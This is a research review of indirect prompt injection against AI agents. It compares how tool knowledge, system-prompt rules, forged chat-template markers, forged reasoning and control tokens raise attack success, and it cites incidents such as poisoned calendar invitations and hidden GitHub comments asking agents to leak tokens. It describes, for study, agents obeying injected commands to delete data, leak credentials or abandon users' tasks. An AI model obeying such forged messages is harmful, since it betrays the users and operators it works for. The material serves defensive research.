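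Neither result shows how much a list of tools would help an attacker. AgentDojo can't show this either, because each of its malicious goals is achievable with the tools in that environment, so even an attacker who knows no names asks for something the agent can do. The comparisons of names and tool calls therefore measure the benefit of naming a tool, but not the benefit of knowing that it exists.

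Outside a benchmark, an uninformed attacker would waste some attempts on tools the agent doesn't have. The number would depend on the agent. Anyone can guess that an email assistant can send email, but a company's internal refund tool is harder to guess. A leaked tool list is probably most useful when the agent has unusual tools.

### Arguments, and what the model fills in

A tool call also needs valid arguments, and an attacker who has seen the schema can supply all of them. The main objection to the idea that this helps the attacker is that the model has the schema too. AgentDojo puts the documentation for every available tool into the agent's prompt, so the model already has the information it needs to turn an injected plain-language request into a call. A language model can often work out which tool and arguments the attacker meant, unlike a database, which rejects an injected SQL query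 that has the wrong column name.

In an example from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the injected text named the agent's money-transfer tool and gave most of the arguments, but left one value for the agent to find in the user's transaction history. The agent got the history by calling a second tool, which the injected text had not named, then found the value and made the transfer.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from ten recent models. It assumes an attacker who does not know which tools the agent has but can query it without limit. The researchers tried seven fixed attack texts on each of 130 AgentDojo cases and counted a case as a success if any of the seven worked. The success rate was 0 percent against Claude Opus 4.7, 0.8 percent against GPT-5.5, 83.1 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90.0 percent against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These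 differences between models are far larger than any effect of names or tool knowledge in the earlier studies.

The researchers then rescored the same attacks, also counting as successes any attempts at the harmful action in which the agent got an argument wrong or left one out. This added at most 5.4 points for any model, and nothing for six of the ten. Once an agent had started to follow the attacker, it nearly always made the call correctly. Better knowledge of the arguments could have corrected only those few failed attempts.

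This limit has two qualifications. AgentDojo's malicious goals already include details that no agent could guess, such as the account to receive the money. Full arguments might also make an agent more willing to act, which this scoring would not show.

None of the attacks in the reported trials succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default system prompt, and the agent often put off financial actions that lacked details. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave this model a different system prompt, which told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. The seven fixed texts then succeeded in 1.5 percent of cases. A fully specified request might have overcome the agent's caution under the default prompt, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

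A model can also fill in a schema only if it can read one. Xie and colleagues noticed that newer versions of Cursor and Claude Code no longer put full tool descriptions in the system prompt. If an agent loads a description only when it needs the tool, the schema may be missing when the model reads the injected text. An attacker who already knows the tool's name and arguments might then have a larger advantage than on AgentDojo.

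### The agent's own rules

The system prompt may contain rules about when the agent may use a tool. In *From Recon to Free Flights* (2026), Amit, a researcher at the security company Akamai, argues that these rules are among the most useful things an attacker can learn. Amit describes a fictional travel-booking agent that must not confirm a booking without a record of successful payment. An attacker who knows this rule supplies false evidence of a payment, and the agent books the flight.

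This seems to work differently from naming a tool, because the model cannot make up for what the attacker leaves out. The model knows the rule, which makes it less likely to follow a simple request to book. Only the attacker has a reason to supply the false evidence, and they must know or guess that the agent will look for it.

However, the scenario is weak evidence. The agent is fictional, Amit does not compare the attack with an uninformed version, and Akamai sells a product meant to stop such attacks. The booking also went through only because the travel agent's flight-booking server accepted any payment reference in the right form without checking that the payment existed. Many attackers could also have guessed that a travel agent requires payment before it issues a ticket.

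Amit claims that a generic injection succeeds as rarely as typing random SQL characters into a form. The results from Zhang and colleagues contradict this for several models. For example, seven fixed texts compromised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in nine cases out of ten. But AgentDojo's malicious goals, such as sending a link or transferring money, don't involve rules that require proof of an earlier step. Generic attacks may do well only when the agent doesn't check a condition before acting.

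Evidence from real products does not settle the question either. Xie and colleagues used recovered system prompts to prepare attacks on coding agents, but they did not run matched attacks prepared without them.

### What the missing controls leave open

The tests of names and tool knowledge all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their results may not apply well to models at the extremes of the range that Zhang and colleagues found. If uninformed attacks already succeed 90 percent of the time, knowledge can add at most 10 percentage points. Developers of well-defended agents are most concerned with the case where uninformed attacks almost never succeed, and there even a small gain from knowledge could matter a great deal.

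Zhang and colleagues also collected attacks from two automated methods and from seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task. The experts could see the agent's responses, including the names and arguments of its tool calls. On a set of banking cases, at least one of the collected attacks succeeded 14.3 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, 19.0 percent against GPT-5.5 and 83.3 percent against GPT-5.4 mini. The fixed texts had succeeded 0, 0.8 and 29.2 percent of the time on the wider set of cases. The experts learned about the tools as they worked, but they also made thousands of attempts, so the results cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of persistence. An attacker who can query an agent at length has both advantages.

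None of these experiments tested the effect of a wrong tool name in the injected text. This matters because leaked prompts go out of date and extracted ones may contain invented details. A wrong user name halved the success rate in one study and barely changed it in another, so the effect of a wrong tool name is hard to predict.

A better experiment would test the same demand in several versions: one in plain language, one with the correct tool names, one with outdated names, and one based on the rules in the system prompt. It should also include a version padded with irrelevant text of the same length, since the renaming study found that the form of a name can matter more than its meaning. All versions should use the same message format, because attacks such as ChatInject change the format as well as the content.

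Such an experiment would have to be large. If the success rate is near 50 percent and the cases are independent, researchers would need about 1,570 cases for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference at the 5 percent significance level. That is more than AgentDojo contains. A four-point difference would take about 2,450 cases, and a two-point difference almost 10,000. Running the same cases in every version would reduce these numbers by an amount that depends on how often the versions succeed on the same cases.

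## Do injections succeed more often when they imitate the agent's own message format?

An attacker who knows an agent's message format can put the same demand inside the markers that the agent's chat template uses for system or user messages, so that a line in a product review resembles an order from the developer. On several open models, this made attacks many times more successful, provided the markers matched the model's own. The gain is less predictable for closed models, and attackers in a large competition on newer models got little from it.

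### The same words with and without markers

Chang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on six open and three closed models. Each attack combined the attacker's request with an emphatic order to ignore earlier instructions. The plain version put both into the tool result as ordinary text. The ChatInject version used the same words but wrapped the order in the markers of a system message and the request in those of a user message. Both versions ran on the same 1,054 cases from InjecAgent and 389 from AgentDojo, so the markers should account for any difference.

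Using each open model's native template raised the attack's average success rate from 15.13 to 45.90 percent on InjecAgent and from 5.18 to 32.05 percent on AgentDojo. All six models became easier to attack, but by very different amounts. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain-text injections but followed 57.3 percent of those written in its template. On AgentDojo, the success rate against the larger gpt-oss model rose from 0.3 to 51.4 percent. Sampling error cannot explain gaps like these, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the 51.4 percent figure is 46.5 to 56.3.

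Imitating Grok-2's message template barely changed the attack success rate on InjecAgent, which went from 16.5 to 17.7 percent, within the margin of error. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the template itself, which separates messages with one light marker and then gives the role as an ordinary word, leaving little to imitate. However, imitating the same template raised the success rate against Grok-2 on AgentDojo from 6.1 to 19.3 percent, so light markers can't be the whole explanation.

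Five of the open models also have markers for tool calls. Imitating those as well raised the average success rate against these five from 51.5 to 58.8 percent on InjecAgent, where the injected text named the actual tools, and from 34.6 to 43.4 percent on AgentDojo, where it mentioned them only vaguely. The gain was no smaller without the names, which fits the weak effect of tool names in other experiments. The added text also restated the attacker's request, so some of the gain may come from repetition. Against gpt-oss on AgentDojo, the success rate fell by four points.

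A third variant used the markers to forge a whole conversation in which the user appears to explain the request and the assistant appears to agree to it. These dialogues succeeded 52.3 percent of the time on InjecAgent and 39.0 percent on AgentDojo, compared with 7.7 and 20.0 percent when the roles were written as ordinary words. Qwen3 was an exception on AgentDojo, where the unmarked dialogue raised the success rate against it from 17.5 to 60.9 percent, slightly more than the markers had achieved without a dialogue (54.8 percent).

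The plain baseline attack was weak. It succeeded against GPT-4o in only 6.4 percent of AgentDojo cases, whereas the standard message that Debenedetti and colleagues tried in 2024, also without role markers, had succeeded in 47.7 percent. Chang and colleagues' most effective template on GPT-4o reached 40.1 percent. The comparison is loose, because Chang and colleagues left out the office workspace and OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. Still, it suggests that markers can make a poor injection roughly as effective as a well-worded one, which is less impressive than the sixfold rise on AgentDojo implies.

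Imitation also has a drawback for the attacker. Agents that obey the forged messages often abandon the user's task, which gives the user a reason to check what the agent did instead. Average utility under attack on AgentDojo fell from 46.4 percent with plain text to 32.6 percent with markers, and Kimi-K2's fell by half.

### What a correct guess is worth

Chang and colleagues also attacked each open model with the templates of the other five, so their results show how much an attacker gains by knowing the right template. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and the "others" columns average the rates for the other five models' templates. The rates come from a second set of results in the paper, which differ from the first by up to 1.8 percentage points.

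| Model | InjecAgent: plain | Native | Others | AgentDojo: plain | Native | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8.6 | 39.4 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 54.8 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss | 0.2 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 4 | 50.1 | 79.3 | 21.8 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.6 | 67.3 | 26.5 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 8.2 |
| Grok-2 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 19.3 | 2.5 |
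| Average | 15.2 | 45.7 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 32.4 | 8.7 |

When a model was paired with its own template, injections succeeded on average 45.7 percent of the time on InjecAgent and 32.4 percent on AgentDojo, across six pairings. Across the 30 pairings with another model's template, the averages were 10.8 and 8.7 percent. Using the right template instead of a wrong one therefore raised the average success rate by about 35 points on InjecAgent and 24 on AgentDojo. By comparison, knowing the user's and model's names added two to four points in the experiments on GPT-4o.

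On InjecAgent, injections that used the agent's own template succeeded 30.5 percentage points more often than plain text, while those that used a wrong template succeeded 4.4 points less often. Guessing the template therefore works better than plain text if the attacker is right more than 13 percent of the time (4.4 / (4.4 + 30.5)). An attacker who picks one of the six templates at random is right 17 percent of the time and would succeed in 16.6 percent of cases, barely more than the 15.2 percent for plain text. On AgentDojo, even the wrong templates beat plain text on average, and a random pick would succeed 12.6 percent of the time instead of 5.2.

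An attacker who guesses the wrong format usually just loses the advantage of imitation, but sometimes does worse than with plain text. This penalty comes mainly from Llama 4, which obeyed plain-text injections in half of the InjecAgent cases and injections with foreign markers in about a fifth. Across the other models, injections succeeded on average 8.6 percent of the time with foreign templates and 8.2 percent with plain text. Grok-2 also became harder to attack with foreign markers, but Kimi-K2 became easier. Foreign markers may backfire because they are just odd strings to the model, which add no authority, clutter the message and may make it look like tampering, but Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

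An injection that uses a template similar to the target model's can succeed almost as often as one that uses the exact template. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 use the same marker to end a message, and each was vulnerable to the other's template. On InjecAgent, Kimi's template succeeded against Qwen3 35.8 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for Qwen3's own. Chang and colleagues measured the templates' similarity by comparing the vectors that language models compute for them, and found that more similar templates transferred better.

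However, an injection gains little from markers that only look right to a human reader. In one check on AgentDojo, the researchers replaced characters in the markers with near-identical ones from other alphabets. Success rates against Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama 4 fell to 17.5, 0.3 and 1.5 percent, about the same as with plain text.

### Control tokens or ordinary text

The native template's advantage may come partly from the tokenizer. *Nameless Tokenization* found that almost all popular open models have tokenizers that by default turn the model's own markers into control tokens, even when someone types them as text. Another model's markers generally stay ordinary text.

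Chang and colleagues reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosting companies, and did not report which hosts converted the injected markers into genuine system markers. If a host did, the test measured a fault in the serving software. If the host split the markers into ordinary text, the model was responding to text that only resembled a system marker. The two cases need different fixes, and the success rates can't be used to tell them apart.

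Deng and colleagues have some evidence that imitated markers can work just by resembling real control tokens. In attacks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they forced the tokenizer to split the imitated markers into ordinary tokens. The probability that the model would begin the attacker's tool call fell only from 100 to 99.99 percent. They had selected cases in which marked text worked and plain text failed, so the result shows that an attack can work without real control tokens, but not how often it would.

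### Closed models and their open relatives

The templates of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are secret, so Chang and colleagues tried seven public ones. These included a template from an open model by each company: gpt-oss for GPT-4o, Grok-2 for Grok-3 and Gemma 3 for Gemini. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Target and benchmark | Plain text | Open relative's template | Range over all seven templates |
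|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 9.6 | 23.6 | 0.7–31.7 |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 6.4 | 40.1 | 2.6–40.1 |
| Grok-3, InjecAgent | 2.3 | 19.7 | 2.4–50.9 |
| Grok-3, AgentDojo | 8.2 | 37.0 | 10.8–37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, InjecAgent | 1.4 | 20.2 | 6.8–27.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo | 8.2 | 10.3 | 1.3–10.3 |

Imitation still worked when the agent's template was secret. Injections that used the related model's template succeeded more often than plain text in all six rows, averaging 21.2 percent against 4.4 percent on InjecAgent and 29.1 percent against 7.6 percent on AgentDojo. An attacker who picked one of the seven templates at random would have succeeded about 16 percent of the time on either benchmark, also more often than with plain text.

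The transfer was uneven, though. All seven templates made Gemini easier to attack on InjecAgent, but five of them made it harder to attack on AgentDojo, where the two-point gain in attack success from Gemma's template is within the margin of error. For GPT-4o on InjecAgent, three templates raised the success rate and four lowered it.

Family resemblance also didn't reliably predict which template would work best. The relative's template did best for all three targets on AgentDojo, but for none of them on InjecAgent. There, Grok-3 was most vulnerable to the template of Google's Gemma, at 50.9 percent. Chang and colleagues infer from the transfer that many closed models use templates similar to the public ones. That may be true, though only the companies can check. A model could also have learned from its training data to treat any familiar role marker as meaningful, whichever template its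 developer uses.

So secrecy had some value in these tests, because it forced the attacker to guess among templates, some of which made the attack less likely to succeed. It loses that value against an attacker who can open an account with the same product, try all seven templates and keep the one that works.

Hiding which model an agent runs on doesn't help much either. Chang and colleagues attacked three open models with text that combined several templates, and it succeeded more often than plain text on all three. However, the mixture always included the target model's own template, so the result does not carry over directly to models whose templates are secret.

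### An attacker who can keep trying

Deng and colleagues studied an attacker who starts without the agent's template but can query the agent and revise the injected text. Their automated attack, Phantom, succeeded in an average of 79.76 percent of AgentDojo cases across seven closed models from the GPT-4, Qwen and Gemini series. An attack using the unmodified template of a related open model succeeded in 54.09 percent, and a plain-text attack in 39.86 percent.

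Deng and colleagues also tested a version of ChatInject with the same wording as their own attack. It succeeded 38.46 percent of the time, slightly less often than plain text, which seems to contradict the results of Chang and colleagues. A stronger plain-text baseline probably explains much of the difference. Deng and colleagues tried five plain-text attacks from AgentDojo and kept the best, which did far better than the plain text in the ChatInject experiments.

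Phantom's 40-point lead over plain text overstates the format's contribution, because Phantom could be adjusted using the agent's responses while the plain text stayed fixed. A plain-text attacker with the same number of attempts might have closed some of the gap. The comparison with the open relative's template is a better measure of how much secrecy helps. An attacker who knew only that public template succeeded more than half the time, and querying the target added another 26 points. Keeping a template secret therefore gives an agent little protection unless its operator also limits or monitors repeated probing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such measures could hinder their method.

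Success varied with the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the attacks in the office workspace, and the researchers suspect that it was too weak at following instructions to carry out the more complex ones. Its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, was better at ignoring plain-text injections but more vulnerable to imitated templates. If Google trained the newer model against injections, the training did not protect it from imitated templates.

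Phantom also disrupted the users' own tasks. In the office workspace, GPT-4.1 completed 76 percent of them under the plain-text attack and 18 percent under Phantom.

### Newer models and human attackers

Neither Chang and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues tested any Claude model or GPT-5, and newer versions have replaced the closed models they did test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 participants in a public competition to attack 13 models, including GPT-5 and three Claude 4.5 models. Only 8,648 attempts (3.2 percent) succeeded. Participants could see the conversation so far and the exact tool call they had to bring about, but not the full tool definitions.

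A language model labeled each attempt with the strategies it used, about four per attempt. Imitated reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies, at 4.3 percent. Success rates were lower for fake delimiters, which pretend to close one message and open another (4.0 percent), imitated tool calls (3.8 percent), forged conversations and forged tool outputs (3.7 percent each), and fake system prompts (3.6 percent). Claiming in words to be the user or an administrator succeeded 3.4 percent of the time.

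The advantage of imitating the format was thus well under a percentage point in most cases. These figures are a poor measure of cause and effect, because participants chose their own strategies, mixed them, and may have saved the elaborate ones for the most resistant models. Most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to show no sign of the attack, which could lower the measured success rate of a method that makes agents drop their task. Even so, if role markers multiplied success rates on these models as they did on GLM-4.5, some sign of it should appear in the more than 56,000 attempts with fake delimiters.

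Imitation did stand out in two narrower comparisons. Fake delimiters were among the three most successful strategies against both the OpenAI and the Claude models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on all the models, those that used fake tool calls, delimiters or messages had the highest transfer rate, around 30 percent.

Injections that imitated the agent's reasoning succeeded much more often in a controlled test. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page with a hidden command to upload a private file. The command alone succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model but one, and 56 to 70 percent of the time with forged reasoning added. This is apparently because models judge who wrote a text partly by its style. An attacker can forge the reasoning without a secret template by knowing roughly how models write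 when they reason.

The choice of role marker affects whether an injection succeeds, even when the forged markers match the prompt around them. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, compared six styles of marker on four models without tools. The genuine parts of each prompt used the same style as the forgery, and the model received everything as one user message. GPT-4o mini abandoned its task for the attacker's in 15 percent of trials with the markers of ChatML, a format its developer OpenAI published in 2023, and in every trial with role names written as ordinary words.

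Rashidi's explanation is that GPT-4o mini does not accept ChatML markers inside a message, which is what a developer would want. The model was still highly vulnerable to injections that used the plainer labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the attacker's instruction in any style, while GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed it 96 percent of the time without any markers, so markers could add little. Sixteen scenarios are too few to rank the styles precisely, but the range from 15 to 100 percent on a single model is too wide to be noise.

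### Imitation in real products

In the best-known case, described in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions into the titles of calendar invitations and sent them to their own Google accounts. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant read the titles and later acted on them. Its actions in the demonstrations included deleting an appointment, switching on a boiler and opening a window.

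These titles imitated the interface by including text resembling the markers at the end of a list of events, as if the calendar's output had ended and something more authoritative had begun. The titles targeting the boiler and the window also imitated the syntax the assistant uses to call its home-automation tool.

The demonstrations do not show whether imitating the agent's format was necessary, because there is no version without it for comparison. Gemini used the deletion tool to remove an appointment in response to a title that contained no imitated call, so call syntax was not essential for every action. Nassi and colleagues argue that such attacks require almost no inside knowledge, and their risk score counts only the victim's email address as required knowledge. But an attacker would first have to learn or guess what the home-automation call looks like.

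The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded with additional confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers that look for injections. The confirmations don't depend on recognising the forgery, because the user still has to approve a request to open a window even if it looks genuine to the model.

Deng and colleagues also tried Phantom on 942 commercial agents within the infrastructure of a large technology company. They found more than 70 vendor-confirmed vulnerabilities. Some let an attacker run commands, and others leaked private data. If each vulnerability belonged to a different agent, about 7 percent of the agents were affected, far less than the benchmark's 79.76 percent. The survey had no plain-text control either, so some of these agents might also have obeyed an injection written as an ordinary sentence.

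One of the vulnerable products was Agentbay, which operates cloud desktops on Alibaba Cloud. The researchers placed their text in the comments of public web pages, and when an agent visited one of these pages to summarise it, they gained control of its desktop. They found a related weakness in OpenHands and AutoGen, two popular open-source frameworks for building agents. When fetching web pages through MCP, both frameworks passed the raw content to the model.

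All of these are researchers' demonstrations. The best evidence on attacks by outsiders is a census of GitHub, where coding agents read bug reports and comments that anyone can write. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that agents receive but GitHub hides from human readers. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or one in 3.3 million items.

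About one attack in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had read the project's public workflow files. In July 2026, for example, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. In a hidden comment, they addressed the agent that looks for duplicate reports, named its shell tool and told it to copy an access token into a field that resembled the agent's normal output.

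Knowing such details did not make the attacks effective. Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, and the other four carried out none. The small model also stopped complying once software removed the hidden comments.

The census also included a format that is even easier to imitate than a chat template. Two thirds of the 2,281 hidden texts came from projects whose agents coordinate by leaving each other notes in public threads to claim a task, hand it over or record its state. Nakibly and Babo found that this practice grew fivefold in four months. The notes are plain text that anyone can read in the thread's source, and anyone who can comment can write one in the same form. Across ten projects, 47 notes recorded that someone had approved a change or that an agent could skip a check.

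## Can a model tell a genuine tool message from an imitation?

Authenticating a message means establishing who sent it. The genuine message must carry a feature that an imitator can't produce, and whoever checks the message must rely on that feature rather than on ones an imitator can copy. For example, a watermark protects a shop from forged banknotes only if forgers can't reproduce it and the cashier looks for it.

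A model that reads a single stream of tokens has little evidence of who wrote each part. An attacker can copy the wording, layout and style of a message, or claim that the text comes from the user. The control tokens that mark roles are the one part of the stream that only the harness is supposed to write. But by default, the tokenizers of almost all popular open models turn typed markers into real control tokens, so the model can't rely on them to tell who wrote a message.

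The software around the model therefore determines whether outsiders can forge a marker. Researchers can test whether the model relies on markers at all by giving it text whose markers point to one author and whose style points to another, then checking which it follows.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

An agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it can tell a genuine tool message from an imitation. An agent that obeys a command on a web page may have mistaken it for one from the user, or it may have registered where the command came from and obeyed anyway. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell instead examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. They trained "role probes", simple classifiers that use a token's activations to estimate which role the model assigns to it.

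Ordinary conversations are poor training material for such a probe, because text under user markers also sounds like a user, and the probe could learn either cue. The researchers instead took 250 non-conversational passages of web text and placed each one under the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's private reasoning. The words were identical in each version, so the probe could succeed only by detecting the effect of the markers.

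The probe is linear. For a token with activation vector h, it computes w·h + b for each of the five roles, using weights learned for that role, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. A passage's score for a role is the average of that role's probability over the passage's tokens. A reasoning score of 85 percent means that the probe gave, on average, an 85 percent probability that the model was treating the text as its own reasoning.

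The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, generated with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had a reasoning score of 85 percent. The score was 83 percent when they removed all the markers. When they put the whole conversation inside user markers, the reasoning score was 85 percent and the user score for the same text was only 2 percent.

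This was one conversation on one model, but a larger test gave similar results. Ye and colleagues ran user messages from 200 real conversations through four open models, first under user markers and then under tool markers, as in an indirect injection. If the models relied on the markers, the user score should have fallen to about zero. Instead, it fell by 3 to 12 percentage points, to between 76 and 88 percent. The tool score never exceeded 20 percent.

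A message's position also affected the role the probes detected. On gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the start of the input had a system score close to 100 percent, while a correctly marked system prompt inserted 100 tokens later scored about 5 percent. This effect is less useful to someone injecting text into a tool result, because tool results always come after the real system prompt and the user's request.

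The probes provide limited evidence. Ye and colleagues could only study models whose activations they could read, and the four they chose have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. A linear probe also assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in activation space. A high user score shows that a message's activations resemble those that user markers produce, but not that this resemblance affects what the model does, so the researchers needed to connect the scores to behaviour.

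### From perceived role to successful attack

They first did this with forged reasoning, adding it to 313 harmful requests that they sent to six OpenAI models as ordinary chat messages. Another language model then rewrote each forgery, keeping its argument but removing the features typical of a model's reasoning. The attack success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. On gpt-oss-20b, the original forgeries had an average reasoning score of 79 percent, higher than the 68 percent average for the model's real reasoning. The rewritten forgeries averaged 29 percent.

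This is good evidence that style has a causal effect. The rewriting may also have made the arguments less persuasive, but persuasiveness seems to have mattered little, since forgeries with absurd justifications succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for plausible ones. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure lowered the success rate from 61 to 26 percent.

User messages don't have such a uniform style, so the researchers used a different method for injections in tool results. They took web pages that an agent had to summarise and hid in them a command to upload a file of credentials. The wording of the command never changed, but the text around it came from 212 templates. Some stated in plain words who had written the command, others imitated the message headers of other models or altered their format, and a few gave no sign of a role. The researchers measured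 the user score of the command alone.

Across 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70 percent in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24 percent of the set but all of the top 5 percent by user score. Merely attributing the command to the user therefore moved its activations towards those that real user markers produce.

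The user score also predicted success among templates that claimed the same role. In a logistic regression that controlled for the claimed role, its coefficient was 6.01 (standard error 1.30). A user score 10 percentage points higher corresponded to odds of success about 1.8 times as high (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 2.4). This is a correlation, since some feature of a template could raise the score and the success rate separately.

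Ye and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that models resist injections by memorising known attacks rather than by perceiving roles correctly. They ran the agent trials on a single small model that was already unusually easy to attack, and they could not probe the closed models that resist best. In the large competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attackers rarely succeeded by claiming to be the user or an administrator. The newer models in that competition may perceive roles better, or they may still misperceive them and refuse for other reasons.

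### Why the right template still matters

Chang and colleagues found that injections in the target model's native template succeeded about four times as often as those in another model's. This suggests that style does not always outweigh markers, since if it did, it should make little difference which model's markers an attacker forges.

The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of a marker. Ye and colleagues found that putting text inside genuine low-ranking markers did little to reduce its apparent authority, while Chang and colleagues greatly increased an instruction's authority by putting forged high-ranking markers around it.

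The probe experiments also enclosed an entire conversation in one pair of markers, so a message could be far from the nearest marker, whereas a forged template puts a new marker right next to the attacker's instruction. The 1,000 agent trials also used plain claims, other models' headers and altered formats, so they did not test the native template's advantage.

Chang and colleagues examined how the markers affect the models' attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. They measured how attention from the last input token was divided between the user's instruction and the attacker's. Adding the native template raised the attacker's share from 47 to 54 percent on Qwen3 and from 49 to 68 percent on gpt-oss. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences a model's output, but the shift is consistent with the success rates.

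Genuine markers can also change how a model treats a statement whose style gives no clue to who wrote it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as a false multiplication, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then put the same claim in a user message, a tool result or a block of system memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these roles led the model to explicitly reject the claim significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

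Some of that gain may come from repetition, because the baseline contained the claim only once. Comparing the outside roles with each other avoids this problem. On arithmetic, the role marker had a large effect on Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected the claim in 60 percent of cases when it came from the user but in only 3 percent when it came from a calculator tool. It had little effect on GPT-4o, which rejected the claim in 90 and 87 percent of cases respectively, or on Qwen2.5 72B, whose rate was the same for both. With 30 problems per combination, small differences could be chance, but Llama's is far too large for that.

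### Control tokens or the same characters as text

Anyone can copy a marker's text, and the forged marker may also reach the model as a control token. Chang and colleagues' check with look-alike letters could not separate the effects of the text and the tokens, because it changed both. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* describes an experiment that changed only the tokens. The researchers gave models pairs of prompts with identical characters, but the forged markers were control tokens in one prompt and ordinary text in the other.

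Splitting a marker into ordinary pieces also makes the prompt longer, so the researchers added the same number of tokens to the control-token version by splitting up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result. They ran 400 InjecAgent cases of each type on each model. The table gives attack success rates in percent and includes a third version that used plain role labels instead of markers.

| Model | Direct harm: control tokens | Same characters as text | Plain labels | Data stealing: control tokens | Same characters as text | Plain labels |
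|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 |

On three of the four models, most of the forged template's effect came from the control tokens, and success rates fell by 39 to 66 percentage points without them. On Llama and Seed-OSS, markers that looked correct to a human reader but reached the model as ordinary text succeeded less often than plain role labels. The reliance on control tokens probably explains much of the native template's advantage, since another model's markers are usually processed as ordinary text.

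Qwen3-8B was the exception, because it responded to the appearance of the markers almost as strongly as to the control tokens. It seems to have worked out the forged roles by reasoning about the text. Suppressing its reasoning cut the success rate of the ordinary-text version on direct-harm cases from 75.3 to 35.8 percent but left the control-token version about as effective as before.

The experiment also explains why Deng and colleagues found almost no effect when they split the markers for the same model. They measured the probability of the attacker's tool call in selected cases. When *Same Bytes* repeated the measurement, that probability was already above 99 percent in every case, which left no room for a difference. When *Same Bytes* counted completed attacks instead, the same way of splitting markers lowered the success rate by 54 percentage points.

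*Nameless Tokenization* reports a result that at first seems to be the opposite. It tested injections in three ordinary language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, and counted an attack as successful if the requested string appeared in the answer. Across five models, injections succeeded an average of 62.4 percent of the time without markers, 92.8 percent with a forged user turn in ordinary text, and 99.9 percent when the same turn contained real control tokens. Imitation markers therefore raised the success rate by 30.4 percentage points, and real tokens raised it by only another 7.1.

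Those models had no instruction to distrust the text they were processing. The researchers then added one sentence to the system prompt telling the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rate of plain injections to 4.1 percent, but the forged turn still succeeded 98.3 percent of the time with control tokens and 50.0 percent without them. On Ministral 3 8B, plain injections never succeeded, while the forged turn succeeded 99.0 percent of the time with control tokens and 23.3 percent without them. Almost anything that looks like a new message may be enough to redirect a model that lacks this instruction. With the instruction, a model is much more likely to follow a forged turn if it contains the real control tokens.

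The defensive sentence's effect varied by model: it stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and none on gpt-oss-20b. Results also differed between forged system messages and forged user turns. With the original system prompt, removing the control tokens from forged system messages raised their average success rate from 46.9 to 68.0 percent.

Forged tool results depended more on control tokens. On the two of five models whose templates had a tool role, forged results succeeded 33.1 percent of the time with control tokens and 7.4 percent without them, even under the undefended prompt. Almost all of the difference came from one model, Qwen3.8 27B. The researchers suggest that a model has little basis for treating text as a tool result unless control tokens mark it as one. That is plausible, but one model is weak evidence for it.

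Keeping control tokens out of attackers' reach does not authenticate messages, because models also accept substitutes for them. *Same Bytes* removed the control tokens from forged messages and then let an attacker search for alternative spellings of the markers. The four models tested respond strongly to real control tokens, but on all of them the best spellings brought success rates to within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack.

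### Training models to respect roles

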